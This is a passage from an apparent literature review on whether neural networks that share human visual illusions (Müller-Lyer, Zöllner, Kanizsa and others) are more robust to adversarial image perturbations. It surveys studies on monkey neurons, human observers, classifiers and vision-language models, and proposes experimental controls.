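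Small perturbations could also reverse a site's apparent preferences. At an average budget of 4, a perturbed image from a site's least preferred category drove it as strongly as images from its most preferred category. At 10, such perturbed images produced about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images from the most preferred category. A budget of 1 was enough to affect the sites' responses, but people comparing the clean and perturbed images noticed the difference only 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

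These results all came from one monkey. They show that copying the sensitivity of individual IT neurons would not make a network more robust than adversarial training already does. The monkey only had to keep its eyes on a dot, so the results don't show that it would have mistaken one object for another.

### Why behaviour might stay stable

Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for the apparent mismatch between sensitive neurons and stable perception. Perception may be less stable than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons.

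Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) soon found support for the first explanation in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They computed perturbations against a standard ResNet-50 and adversarially trained versions of it. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose among nine animal categories. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, perturbations from the standard network barely changed their answers, while those from a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of them. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph from the target category within the same budget had no such effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

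The table puts the budgets on a common scale so that these results are easier to compare. For each budget, it gives the shift that would use it up if every value in a 224-pixel-wide colour image changed by the same amount.

| Even shift, in steps out of 255 | Subjects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Monkey IT sites | Guo and colleagues measured a response, though people could hardly detect the change |
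| 2 | People, unlimited time | 52% chose the adversarial option of a pair (Veerabadran and colleagues) |
| 2.6 | Monkey IT sites | Least preferred images matched the response to preferred ones |
| 20 | People, 200 ms | About 90% of answers changed (Gaziv and colleagues) |
| 32 | People, 63–71 ms | 4 to 9 points more errors than the control (Elsayed and colleagues) |

Gaziv and colleagues used a smaller perturbation budget and a longer exposure than Elsayed and colleagues, but had a far greater effect on people. The tasks differed, but the choice of network probably explains much of the gap, since attacks made with standard networks affected people only weakly in both studies. Human robustness to perturbations from standard networks is therefore poor evidence of human robustness in general.

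It is less clear that people were making mistakes at a budget of 30. Gaziv and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the original photograph's label. But if an attack draws visible frog features over a dog, "frog" may be a reasonable answer. Guo and colleagues cite work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that, above an $\ell_2$ budget of about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in another object. The results also don't refute Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture, which concerns shifts of at most 2.55 steps per pixel value. Even so, disrupting people's answers took only about twice the perturbation needed to cause the same disruption in a separately trained copy of the robust network. That is a much smaller advantage for people than comparisons with standard networks suggest.

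The second explanation, correction across many neurons, works at least in principle. Suppose a decision depends on the average response of 100 neurons, and an attack raises one neuron's response by three standard deviations without changing the others. The average rises by only 0.03 standard deviations. An attack aimed at the decision could raise all 100 responses by half a standard deviation, which would raise the average by the same amount. Averaging protects the decision only from the first attack, so we can't infer how robust behaviour is from the sensitivity of single neurons.

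Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) reported a follow-up on three monkeys in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They looked for image changes that would drive a chosen IT site without changing the other recorded sites, and showed that attacks can be this selective. One site normally gave 54 to 294 spikes per second across the unaltered images, and the perturbed versions raised it to 514 on average, with little change at the other sites. In tests that targeted combinations of sites, the intended effect was about 2.6 times the unintended one.

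The altered pictures looked nearly the same as the originals, and Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many patterns of activity in IT may correspond to the same percept. If so, much of the sensitivity that Guo and colleagues measured might not affect what an animal sees. But Guo and colleagues typically recorded from about ten sites in an area with roughly 10 million neurons, and they did not ask the monkeys to report what they saw. Measuring both neural activity and categorization during the same attack would be a better test.

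*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses existing brain scans to attack models of human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. It reports better results for adversarially trained models than for standard ones, but describes the effect of such perturbations on real brain responses as unknown.

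### Other possible sources of human robustness

Even if people resist attacks better than networks do, the reason may be unrelated to their illusions. Veerabadran and colleagues list several other differences between people and networks. People learn from surroundings richer than collections of photographs, use vision for many tasks, and represent objects in three dimensions. The visual cortex also has extensive feedback connections, which ordinary feedforward networks lack. Any of these differences could improve robustness, with or without also causing illusions.

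No one can remove the Müller-Lyer illusion from a person, leave the rest of their vision intact and measure their robustness again. None of these experiments measured how strongly participants experienced illusions. Researchers could test whether people who experience stronger illusions are less swayed by perturbations, but those people might also differ in eyesight, attention or willingness to guess, so even a clear correlation would not establish the cause.

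## Tests of which networks show geometric illusions

Researchers can measure how strong an illusion is in a network and then attack the same network using its true gradients, which they can't do with a person. But to compare the robust accuracy of networks that share a human illusion with that of networks that don't, they must first classify the networks correctly. Suppose networks that share the illusion average 60% robust accuracy and an equal number of other networks average 50%. If an unreliable illusion test misclassifies a fifth of each group, the averages become 58% and 52%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. If it misclassifies two-fifths, the gap is only 2 points. Errors this large are plausible, because published tests have given opposite results for the same network.

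### The MindSet procedure

Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *MindSet*, provide images and code for running 30 psychology experiments on networks. Their method for the Müller-Lyer illusion uses a readout:

1. Take a trained network, keep its weights fixed and attach a readout to one layer.
2. Train the readout to estimate the length of a line in pictures where the fins lie scattered across the canvas, away from the line. The standard set has about 5,000 such pictures, with different line lengths, line positions and fin angles.
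3. Run the network on true Müller-Lyer figures, with the fins attached, and record the estimates.
4. Check the direction of the errors. Lines with splayed fins should come out too long and lines with folded-back fins too short.
5. Check that the errors grow as the fins become sharper, as the illusion does in people.

Training the readout on the scattered figures in step 2 teaches it to handle extra strokes without teaching it to correct for the illusion, because the scattered fins carry no information about length. A readout trained on plain lines might make errors on the illusion figures only because it had never seen extra strokes. One trained on true Müller-Lyer figures with correct lengths could learn to compensate for the fins, which would remove the error that researchers want to measure.

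If $h(x)$ is the list of a layer's responses to image $x$, the readout computes $\hat\ell(x)=w\cdot h(x)+b$, and training adjusts only $w$ and $b$. Its percentage error on a line of true length $\ell$ is $e=100\,(\hat\ell-\ell)/\ell$. It helps to split the errors on the two figures into a gap and a shared part:

$$G=e_{\text{splayed}}-e_{\text{folded}},\qquad C=\tfrac12\,\big(e_{\text{splayed}}+e_{\text{folded}}\big).$$

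The gap $G$ measures the illusion. The shared error $C$ measures how far off the estimates are for both figures alike, which can have causes unrelated to the direction of the fins.

The toolbox treats other illusions similarly. For the tilt illusion, in which a striped surround changes the apparent angle of a striped disc, the readout learns from discs without a surround. People see the disc as tilted away from the surround, most strongly when the two angles differ by about 20°, and slightly toward it when they differ by 70° to 80°. A network is unlikely to reproduce this pattern by accident, because its error has to change sign as the difference grows.

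### Results from 15 networks

Biscione and colleagues applied the method to the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions and to the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical stacked arcs looks longer. They tested 15 networks, some convolutional and some vision transformers. Most of them score well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that compares networks with primate brain recordings and behaviour.

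Biscione and colleagues write that the networks "consistently failed to show evidence" of the Müller-Lyer illusion. The layer-by-layer results are less clear. Most readouts did not carry over from the scattered figures to the real ones, and their errors were too large to show whether the illusion was present. Biscione and colleagues suspect that the readouts were too simple or did not train for long enough. The transformers gave the most plausible estimates. Readouts from the middle layers of the large version of DeiT3 overestimated the length of lines with splayed fins and underestimated the length of lines with folded-back fins, as people do. By the final layer, the estimates for both figures were far too short.

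These accounts can differ because the summary uses only one layer from each network, the one with the largest difference between the two figures. The estimates may not make sense in that layer. Searching for the best layer also makes false matches more likely. If each of 50 independent layers had a 5% chance of producing a human-looking pattern by luck, at least one would do so 92% of the time. Real layers depend on one another, so the actual probability would be lower. Biscione and colleagues themselves call this way of choosing a layer uninformative.

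The networks did not clearly match human perception on the other two illusions either. For the Ebbinghaus figure, the network that best separated the two versions overestimated the size of the disc among large discs, the opposite of the human illusion. For the Jastrow figure, most networks erred in the same direction as humans at the selected layer, but some estimates were about ten times the true size, and there was no systematic effect across all layers.

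Biscione and colleagues propose the check that uses sharper fins but report no result for it, so even the large DeiT3 has passed only part of the test, at some of its layers.

### Tests that compare whole pictures

Some researchers avoid readouts by comparing a network's overall response to different pictures. In *Exploring Perceptual Illusions in Deep Neural Networks*, Ward (2019) showed people an illusion figure above two plain items, one the same size as the relevant part of the figure and the other longer or shorter. People picked the better match. Ward then ran similar trials on VGG-19, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, and recorded the activity of its last fully connected layer before the category labels. The item whose activity was closer to that of the illusion figure, measured by cosine distance, counted as the network's choice.

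Ward tested four illusions. In the fourth, the vertical-horizontal illusion, a vertical line usually looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length.

| Figure | Error in people | Error in VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer, splayed fins | +22% | −5% |
| Müller-Lyer, folded-back fins | −16% | −37% |
| Ebbinghaus, small surrounding discs | +9% | +59% |
| Ebbinghaus, large surrounding discs | −8% | +49% |
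| Ponzo, upper line | +24% | no usable estimate |
| Vertical-horizontal, vertical line | +1% | no usable estimate |

Ward concludes that VGG-19 shows the Müller-Lyer illusion but not the others. The network's gap of 32 points, close to the 38 points in people, supports this. But its shared error is −21%, compared with +3% in people, so its estimates for both lines were too short. The same data would fail step 4 of the MindSet procedure, which requires errors in opposite directions.

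The Ebbinghaus gap was also in the same direction as in people, at 10 points against their 17, but the shared error was +54%. Ward suggests that this error may have arisen because the whole figure is larger than the plain disc next to it. The measure cannot isolate the central disc, or the shaft of a Müller-Lyer figure. Splayed fins make the whole figure wider, so they could produce a gap even if the layer held no usable information about the shaft. Ward argues against this explanation for the Müller-Lyer result because a network that responded to overall size should have overestimated both lines. This argument rules out a response to overall size alone, but not a response to a mixture of overall size and other differences between the pictures.

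The vertical-horizontal result is weak evidence about the network, because people barely showed the illusion in this experiment. Ward also tested VGG-16 and Inception v3, a more complex classifier. For the Müller-Lyer figure, Inception v3 did not differ significantly from people (p = 0.457), although this doesn't establish that they were the same.

*Exploring Deep Neural Networks in Simulating Human Vision through Five Optical Illusions* (2024) used a better comparison for the Müller-Lyer figure, because both pictures had fins. Thirteen men adjusted finned lines until they looked as long as plain lines of ten different lengths. This produced pairs of lines, one with splayed fins and one with folded-back fins, that looked equally long but differed in physical length. If a network shared the illusion, its activity should be most similar for the pairs that people saw as equal. VGG-16, VGG-19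 and two versions of DenseNet, another convolutional classifier, showed this pattern. When the lines were instead matched by physical length, the networks' activity was most similar for pairs of different lengths, as the illusion predicts.

AlexNet and both versions of Inception showed no clear Müller-Lyer effect, even though one of those versions, Inception v3, was the network whose results were closest to people's in Ward's experiment. The two studies used different figures and measures of distance, and their copies of Inception v3 may have had different weights, so it is unclear which difference caused the conflicting results.

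For the Poggendorff figure, the 2024 study compared each original picture with a version that people had adjusted until the slanting line looked continuous. All 12 networks responded similarly to both, and the study presents this as a human-like illusion. But each pair had the same bar and nearly the same line, so a network without any illusion would also have responded similarly. A better test would use two altered pictures, with one part of the line shifted by the same distance in opposite directions. If a network has the illusion, its response to the original should be closer to its response to the picture shifted in the direction that people perceive.

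The Zöllner results had the same pattern in all 12 networks, but the study calls this evidence inconclusive because its heatmaps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected a network's output, covered the whole figure instead of the lines whose tilt people misjudge. That objection is reasonable, but the weakness of the comparison applies equally to the Poggendorff result. One of the 12 networks was VGG-16. Benjamin and colleagues had already used a readout of orientation from that network and found that its errors on the Zöllner figure went in the same direction as people's.

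### Networks trained to judge length or tilt

Another approach is to train the whole network on the judgement itself. Mamaev and Gorbunov's *Spatial Simulation of the Müller-Lyer Illusion Genesis with Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a 2013 model by Zeman and colleagues that reproduced the Müller-Lyer illusion without any experience of three-dimensional scenes. However, its performance differed from people's, so depth perception may still contribute to the illusion.

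The depth explanation starts from the corners of buildings and rooms. At the near corner of a building, the lines of the roof and the ground recede from the vertical edge and look like folded-back fins. At the far corner of a room, the lines of the ceiling and the floor come towards the viewer and look like splayed fins. If the two edges are the same length in a picture, the far one must actually be taller. According to this explanation, people apply the same correction for distance to flat drawings, where it is wrong.

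Mamaev and Gorbunov trained 30 small convolutional networks on the same 500 computer-generated pictures of block-shaped rooms and buildings. Each network had to estimate the real height of an edge in pictures taken from varying distances and angles. They then tested the networks on six pairs of Müller-Lyer figures, four of which replaced the usual fins with other shapes, such as squares and circles. In every pair, all 30 networks gave a higher estimate for the line that looks longer to people.

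The effect was consistent but small. For the classic figures, the gap was about 0.08 against an average estimate of 3.17, or 2.5%. The people in Ward's experiment showed a gap of 38 points. On new pictures of rooms and buildings, the networks' average error was −0.18, more than twice the size of the illusion. The direction of the fins had a large statistical effect (η² = 0.82), which reflects how uniformly the 30 networks responded rather than how far they misjudged the lines.

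The effect also grew when the arrowheads were wider. Mamaev and Gorbunov treat this width as an angle. If the wider arrowheads did have a larger angle between the fins, the trend is the opposite of the one in people, who see a stronger illusion when the angle is smaller.

The evidence that depth perception caused the effect is weak. The largest effects came from the figures with squares and circles, which have no obvious connection with corners in depth. Mamaev and Gorbunov did not train a comparison group on flat drawings, and Zeman and colleagues had already shown that the effect does not require three-dimensional training. Biscione and colleagues cite evidence that fish show the illusion, and Ward cites a study in which children were susceptible to it as soon as they gained sight after early blindness. Neither finding fits well with the idea that the illusion comes from long experience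 of seeing buildings.

What counts as an error depends on what the networks learned to estimate, which was an object's real height rather than its length in the picture. If splayed fins indicated the far corner of a room, a higher estimate would be correct. An attack on such a network would also need a target defined by real height, because a change that makes an edge look further away could change the right answer.

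In *Brain-like illusion produced by Skye’s Oblique Grating in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Yoshida and Li (2024) used a figure in which small black and white diamonds placed along horizontal bars make the bars look tilted. They made 144 versions by varying the colour of the bars and the size and arrangement of the diamonds. Twenty-three people adjusted plain bars to match the tilt they saw, which was at most about 0.8°. The researchers labelled the 55 versions with an average tilt above 0.4° "illusion" and the other 89 "no illusion".

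They then fine-tuned eight standard classifiers, continuing their training on a new task: separating strongly from weakly tilted bars. The training set had 24,000 pictures in which the tilt was real, and all eight networks exceeded 90% accuracy on new pictures of this kind. The test used the 144 illusion figures, whose bars are horizontal. A network that measured physical tilt correctly would always answer "no illusion" and score 89 out of 144, or 61.8%, while a network with the human illusion would score higher.

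ResNet-101, a convolutional classifier, agreed with people on 90.3% of the figures. VGG-19 scored 61.8%, and the other six networks scored between 74.3% and 88.2%. For each network, Zhang, Yoshida and Li repeated the training 1,000 times with shuffled labels. Every network except VGG-19 scored above the 95th percentile of its shuffled runs.

However, colour could explain much of this success. All 60 figures with green, spring green, yellow-green, cyan or yellow bars were in the "no illusion" group. Answering "no illusion" for those five colours and "illusion" for the other seven would classify 115 of the 144 figures correctly (80%) without measuring tilt. The networks could learn this rule only if colour also went with tilt in the training pictures. Shuffling the labels would not reveal whether they had learned it, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with colour as well as with tilt.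 Training on pictures in which every colour appeared equally often at every tilt would settle whether colour explains the success.

The labels also do not record whether the bars seem to tilt clockwise or anticlockwise. ResNet-101 may therefore reproduce how the illusion varies in strength, but the test does not show that its errors go in the same direction as people's.

### Why verdicts on one network can differ

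Whether a layer shows an illusion can depend on how it is measured. In *Do deep neural networks perceive contextual visual illusions?*, Jang and Sinha (2025) tested ImageNet-trained classifiers on four size illusions, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo figures. The strength of the response at the target's location followed the target's physical size and did not change with its surroundings. But when they decoded size from the whole pattern of activity, human-like errors appeared in the deeper layers. These results are preliminary and come from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes.

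An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose two units respond to a line with activities of 6 and 4, and different fins change these to 4 and 6. The total stays at 10, so it shows no illusion. A readout that estimates length as 10 times the first activity plus 11 times the second gives 104 for the first figure and 106 for the second, which is a small illusion. With equal weights, the readout would show none. The estimated length therefore depends on the readout as well as the network, and a single readout can't establish how the network uses that information when it names objects.

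The choice of layer matters for a similar reason. Jang and Sinha found their effects in deep layers, the DeiT3 effect was in middle layers, and Ward tested only layers near the end of the network. Zhang and colleagues found that ResNet-101's responses to the illusion figures and to bars that were actually tilted were most alike in early layers. But these pictures differ by less than a degree of tilt, so early layers would respond to them similarly even in a network that doesn't show the illusion.

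Fine-tuning also makes it harder to relate a network's illusions to its adversarial robustness, because it changes the weights. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-101 learned to judge tilt over 100 passes through the new pictures, which could have changed both its illusion and its vulnerability to attacks. Robust accuracy measured on the original ResNet-101 would not apply to the fine-tuned network, and the original might not show the illusion. The MindSet readout leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so a researcher can test the illusion and robust accuracy on the same network.

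Researchers have to choose control figures that suit the explanation they want to exclude. Scattered fins help exclude clutter as the cause, and Müller-Lyer pairs in which both lines have fins remove the difference between plain and finned lines. Neither control shows that learning to recognize objects caused the illusion. Showing that would require the same test on an untrained copy of the network, which Benjamin and colleagues did not report either.

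### Vision-language models and remembered answers

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and answer in words, so researchers can test them without a readout. But famous illusions appear in their training data, often with an explanation. When a model answers that the two lines in a Müller-Lyer figure are equal, it may be repeating a textbook answer without comparing the lines.

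In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 vision-language models on 27 illusions of size, brightness and orientation, including the Müller-Lyer figure. They altered the classic pictures so that the usual answer became wrong, for example by making two equal items clearly different in size. They also made control versions of both sets without the surrounding shapes that cause the illusion. For each picture, they asked whether the items were the same and, separately, whether they were different. A model scored only if both answers were right.

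OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. Answering both questions at random would give 25%, so the low score means the model usually gave the answer that is correct for the original illusion. On the controls, it scored 96.6% for the original sizes and 52.2% for the altered ones. It missed many real differences even in these simple pictures, but far more when the picture looked like a known illusion. These scores are averages over all the illusions, so the score for the Müller-Lyer figure alone may differ.

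Other models failed differently. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 depended on how strongly the researchers had altered the picture, which suggests that the image had some influence on its answers. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same answer to the two opposite questions 47% of the time, so little can be inferred from its answers about what it can see.

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, found a similar bias in Google's Gemini Flash models, which they gave tools to draw on and crop pictures. For figures like the Hering illusion, a model would often draw a straight reference line next to a visibly curved line, and then report that the curved line was straight. Wang and Wang attribute this to the training data, in which pictures that look like illusions nearly always are illusions. They doubt that the models have inherited human perceptual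 errors, because the models' mistakes are nearly always the familiar answer. They mostly describe individual transcripts, so their evidence does not show how common the behaviour is.

The remembered answer in these experiments is usually the physically correct one, which makes a model look immune to the illusion. If asked which line *looks* longer, however, a model that had read about the Müller-Lyer illusion could name the line with splayed fins, and the experimenter would record a human-like error even though the model had not misjudged the lengths. A simple control would be to delete the lines and leave only the fins. If the model still gave the usual answer, that answer could not have come from comparing the lines.

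### Illusion results and attacks on the same networks

None of these studies attacked the networks it tested. Researchers have attacked other networks with the same architecture, such as the ResNet-50 classifiers in the experiments on people and monkeys, but networks that share an architecture can have different weights and training data. Measuring adversarial robustness would be fairly easy for standard classifiers with public weights. However, networks without adversarial training may all score close to zero at the usual perturbation budget, so researchers would need to test several smaller budgets to find any difference.

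| Network | Illusion | Match with people | Same network attacked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Zöllner, Hering | Human direction with a readout (Benjamin and colleagues); Zöllner inconclusive in a whole-picture test (*Exploring Deep Neural Networks*) | No |
| VGG-19 | Müller-Lyer | Human-like gap, but both lines too short (Ward); match (*Exploring Deep Neural Networks*) | No |
| VGG-19 | Ebbinghaus, Ponzo | Weak for Ebbinghaus, none for Ponzo (Ward) | No |
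| Inception v3 | Müller-Lyer | Match (Ward); no match (*Exploring Deep Neural Networks*) | No |
| DeiT3, large version | Müller-Lyer | Human direction in middle layers only (Biscione and colleagues) | No |
| ResNet-50 | Müller-Lyer | No match (Biscione and colleagues) | Not in this study; others attacked ResNet-50 networks |
| 30 small networks trained on 3D scenes | Müller-Lyer | Human direction, gap of about 2.5% (Mamaev and Gorbunov) | No |
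| ResNet-101, fine-tuned on tilt | Skye's oblique grating | 90.3% agreement, but colour may contribute (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
| VGG-19, fine-tuned on tilt | Skye's oblique grating | No match (Zhang and colleagues) | No |
| GPT-5 | 27 illusions, including Müller-Lyer | No evidence of a match; answers mostly follow the famous version (Sun and colleagues) | No |

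## Experiments that make networks more human-like and then attack them

A literature search found no experiment that carries out the proposal of Gomez-Villa and colleagues for geometric illusions, though one may exist. Such an experiment would attack classifiers that share a geometric illusion with humans and similar classifiers that do not. The closest match is the fly model of Garcia-Duran and colleagues, which connects an attack with a motion illusion.

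Zhang's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Optical Illusions in Assessing Deep Neural Networks and Human Vision*, gives vulnerability to attack as one reason to study illusions in networks. Its table of contents lists experiments on the Müller-Lyer figure, on five illusions in 12 classifiers, on networks that process video and on human brain scans, but no adversarial attacks. Zhang found that the networks with illusion effects tended to have relatively simple architectures. This complicates comparisons of existing networks, because a difference in robust accuracy could come from the architecture instead of the illusion.

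Several groups have avoided some of that problem by deliberately changing one network. Some trained networks on illusion figures or built networks that respond to illusory contours. Others made networks human-like in another respect and attacked them. To answer the question, a study would have to measure the illusion, use a strong attack and include a control that separates the effect of human likeness from that of extra training.

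### Training on geometric illusions

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Geometric Visual Illusions as Perceptual Inductive Biases for Vision Models*, trained classifiers on geometric illusions to test whether this would help them recognize objects. They generated drawings of the Müller-Lyer, Poggendorff, Zöllner and vertical-horizontal illusions, and of the closely related Hering and Wundt illusions. They also made matching controls without the elements that cause the illusion, such as Müller-Lyer lines without arrowheads. They labelled illusion figures 1 and controls 0.

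The researchers mixed these drawings into ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, and fine-tuned two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). They compared three ways of combining the tasks:

- SINGLE has one output layer with 102 scores, for the 100 objects, "illusion" and "no illusion";
- MULTI has two output layers, one for the objects and one for the illusion labels;
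- MIX also has two output layers, but the object layer includes "illusion" as a 101st category.

Training for a baseline group used only the photographs. Each combination of network and method ran ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the average accuracy and, for the photographs only, the standard deviation across runs.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ViT, photographs | ResNet-50, illusion labels | ViT, illusion labels |
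|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.11% ± 0.23 | 87.24% ± 0.27 | – | – |
| SINGLE | 85.14% ± 0.28 | 87.43% ± 0.31 | 79.8% | 84.0% |
| MULTI | 85.05% ± 0.20 | 87.42% ± 0.25 | 92.2% | 85.5% |
| MIX | 85.13% ± 0.15 | 87.59% ± 0.26 | 83.3% | 84.3% |

Illusion training made no clear difference to the ResNet-50's accuracy. The ViT's accuracy rose by at most 0.35 percentage points, or roughly one more correct answer per 300 photographs. Based on the spread between runs, that gain has a standard error of about 0.12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though it is the largest of six comparisons. The other two ViT gains are only about 1.5 times their standard errors.

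It is less clear that the illusions caused the gain. The baseline networks did not train on any drawings, so another task with line drawings might have helped just as much. A better control would train networks to sort the same drawings by a neutral property, such as line thickness. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on illusion figures of nine strengths, set by properties such as the angle of the arrowheads. Accuracy on the photographs stayed flat across all nine. If a human perceptual bias caused the gain, we might expect the strength of the illusion to affect accuracy.

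The bigger problem is that the networks learned to recognize illusion figures, not to make the errors people make. To tell a Müller-Lyer figure from its control, a network only has to detect the arrowheads. It could do this perfectly while estimating both lengths correctly or making the opposite error to people's. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether the networks misjudged lengths or angles, and they did not attack the networks.

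Changing the labels could turn Yang and colleagues' experiment into a direct test. One group of networks would learn to output the length that people report for each figure, and another would learn the measured length. Both groups would train on the same drawings for the same time, so the human error would be the only planned difference. Researchers could then test both groups with adversarial attacks on photographs. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each network in about 15 minutes on a workstation with four graphics cards, so 20 similar networks would take about five hours.

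This test would need fairly large images. When Yang and colleagues reduced the drawings to 32 pixels across, their networks scored only 58% to 68% on the illusion labels, and always answering "no illusion" would score 60%. At that size, slanted lines have only a few coarse angles. Accuracy on the photographs also fell by 7 to 10 points with the MIX method. CIFAR-10, whose images are this size, would be a poor choice for studying both properties together.

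### Feedback that fills in missing contours

Researchers can also build a network around a mechanism that may cause an illusion in the brain. In the Kanizsa square, four black discs sit at the corners of an imaginary square, each missing the quarter that faces the centre. People see a square with sharp edges, although the page between the discs is blank. These edges are called illusory contours, and they differ from geometric illusions, in which people misjudge a length or an angle.

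Recordings from visual cortex suggest that feedback from higher to lower areas contributes to such contours. Predictive coding, a theory that Rao and Ballard introduced to neuroscience, gives this feedback a specific role. Pang, O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, built a small network that works in this way:

1. The image passes up through three layers, as in an ordinary network.
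2. Each higher layer computes a prediction of the activity in the layer below.
3. The network measures the error, which is the difference between the prediction and the actual activity.
4. The lower layer's activity moves towards the prediction, and the higher layer's activity changes so that its next prediction will be better.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times while the image and the weights stay fixed.

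If $e_n(t)$ is the activity of layer $n$ at step $t$, the update is

$$e_n(t+1)=\beta F_n+\lambda d_n+(1-\beta-\lambda)\,e_n(t)-\alpha\nabla\epsilon_{n-1}.$$

Here $F_n$ is the input from the layer below, $d_n$ is the prediction from the layer above, and $\nabla\epsilon_{n-1}$ is the gradient of the error in layer $n$'s prediction of the layer below. Pang and colleagues mostly used $\beta=0.2$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$.

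A simplified example shows how this can produce a contour. Suppose a unit responds to an edge midway between two of the discs. The image has no edge there, so $F=0$ and the unit's activity starts at 0. The layer above responds to the aligned corners and predicts an activity of 1. Without the last term, the unit's activity rises to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.219, and approaches $\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)$, or one third. The unit therefore signals a faint edge where the image is blank. If $\lambda$ is zero, its activity stays at zero.

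Pang and colleagues first trained their network to reconstruct small photographs, to teach it how contours usually continue. They then trained it to tell real squares from groups of four cut discs in random orientations. The test included two new arrangements of the discs. In one, all the cuts faced inwards, which produces the illusion in people, and in the other they all faced outwards, which does not.

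After 100 steps, the network gave the illusory square a probability of 0.478 of being a real square, compared with 0.201 for the outward-facing discs. Three networks without feedback gave both figures probabilities of 0.002 or 0.003. Two of these had about as many parameters as the feedback network, so size does not explain the difference. Setting $\lambda$ to zero in the trained network removed the illusion, and a larger $\alpha$ weakened it. Networks that were trained only on simple shapes, without photographs, responded similarly to both figures.

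These controls make it likely that feedback and experience with photographs caused the illusion in this network. The illusory contour was faint, however. In the network's reconstruction of the image, brightness inside and outside the illusory square differed by about 0.02 of the full range, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for a real square. Feedback also raised the probability of "square" for the outward-facing discs, so part of its effect was a general shift towards that answer.

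The same unit can be used to work out how feedback might affect an attack. Suppose a perturbation changes the unit's input from below by $\delta$ and changes the prediction from above by $\Delta d$. The final activity then changes by

$$\frac{\beta\delta+\lambda\Delta d}{\beta+\lambda}.$$

If the prediction does not change, the unit's activity changes by $\tfrac{2}{3}\delta$, so feedback removes a third of the disturbance. But an attack on a classifier aims to change its higher layers. If the prediction changes by $2\delta$, the unit's activity changes by $\tfrac{4}{3}\delta$, which is more than it would without feedback. The connection that fills in the contour can weaken an attack or strengthen it, depending on whether the attack changes the layer above.

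Pang and colleagues cite earlier studies, including their own group's work on the same algorithm, in which predictive-coding networks were more robust to random or adversarial noise. Even if those gains survive strong attacks, they would not show that the illusion causes the robustness, because feedback could produce each independently. To see whether robustness and the illusion change together, researchers could attack one trained network at several values of $\lambda$ and measure the illusory contour at each. Keeping the weights fixed would remove most differences in training, but they would still have to check clean accuracy at every setting.

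The attack in such a test has to follow the gradient through every feedback step. On its first pass, Pang and colleagues' network gave the illusory square an essentially zero probability of being a real square, but after 100 steps the probability was almost one half. The first pass and the final answer are therefore very different functions of the image, so an attack computed only on the first pass is in effect a transfer attack from another network. Surviving it would show little about how robust the final answer is.

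### A network built for illusory contours

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, designed a network called ICPNet for another kind of illusory contour. In an abutting grating, two sets of parallel lines meet with an offset, and people see a contour running through the line ends. In the test images, the lines inside a handwritten digit are offset from the lines outside it, so no continuous edge marks the digit's outline.

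After training only on ordinary handwritten digits, ICPNet had to identify the digits in the gratings. Most of the seven standard networks in the comparison scored close to 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing among ten digits. Zhang and colleagues highlight an average of 89.39% for ICPNet, but this covers only four of the six line spacings they tested. The table shows the averages over four line orientations, with human results from an earlier experiment by Fan and Zeng.

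| Line spacing in pixels | ICPNet | People |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.3% | 98.3% |
| 6 | 98.5% | not available |
| 8 | 46.3% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 96.5% | not available |
| 12 | 34.8% | not available |
| 14 | 88.2% | not available |

ICPNet's accuracy averages 73.1% over the six spacings. It responds to illusory contours far better than the standard networks, but its errors do not vary with spacing as people's do. Its accuracy falls by about half between spacings of 6 and 8, while people do almost equally well at 4 and 8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network has a perceptual bias of its own. All three weak results are at multiples of four pixels, so the cause may be the regular intervals at which the network samples the image.

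Other parts of the design improved accuracy more than feedback did. At a spacing of 6, adding feedback raised average accuracy from 35.6% to 43.4%, and replacing the first layer with filters that cover several scales then raised it to 97.8%. At a spacing of 4, the largest improvement came from training the network to detect edges as a second task, which raised accuracy from 25.5% to 74.3%. Reducing the edge task's weight in training from 0.01 to 0.008 cut accuracy at that spacing to 40.1%.

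Zhang and colleagues did not attack ICPNet, but the six versions they built to test its components would be useful for studying robustness. All six correctly identify between 99.4% and 99.7% of ordinary digits, though they differ greatly in their response to illusory contours. If robust accuracy rose along with that response, better clean accuracy could not explain the result. The filters or the edge training still could, because they might affect robustness in other ways. Results on digits also might not apply to photographs.

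### What a transfer attack leaves open

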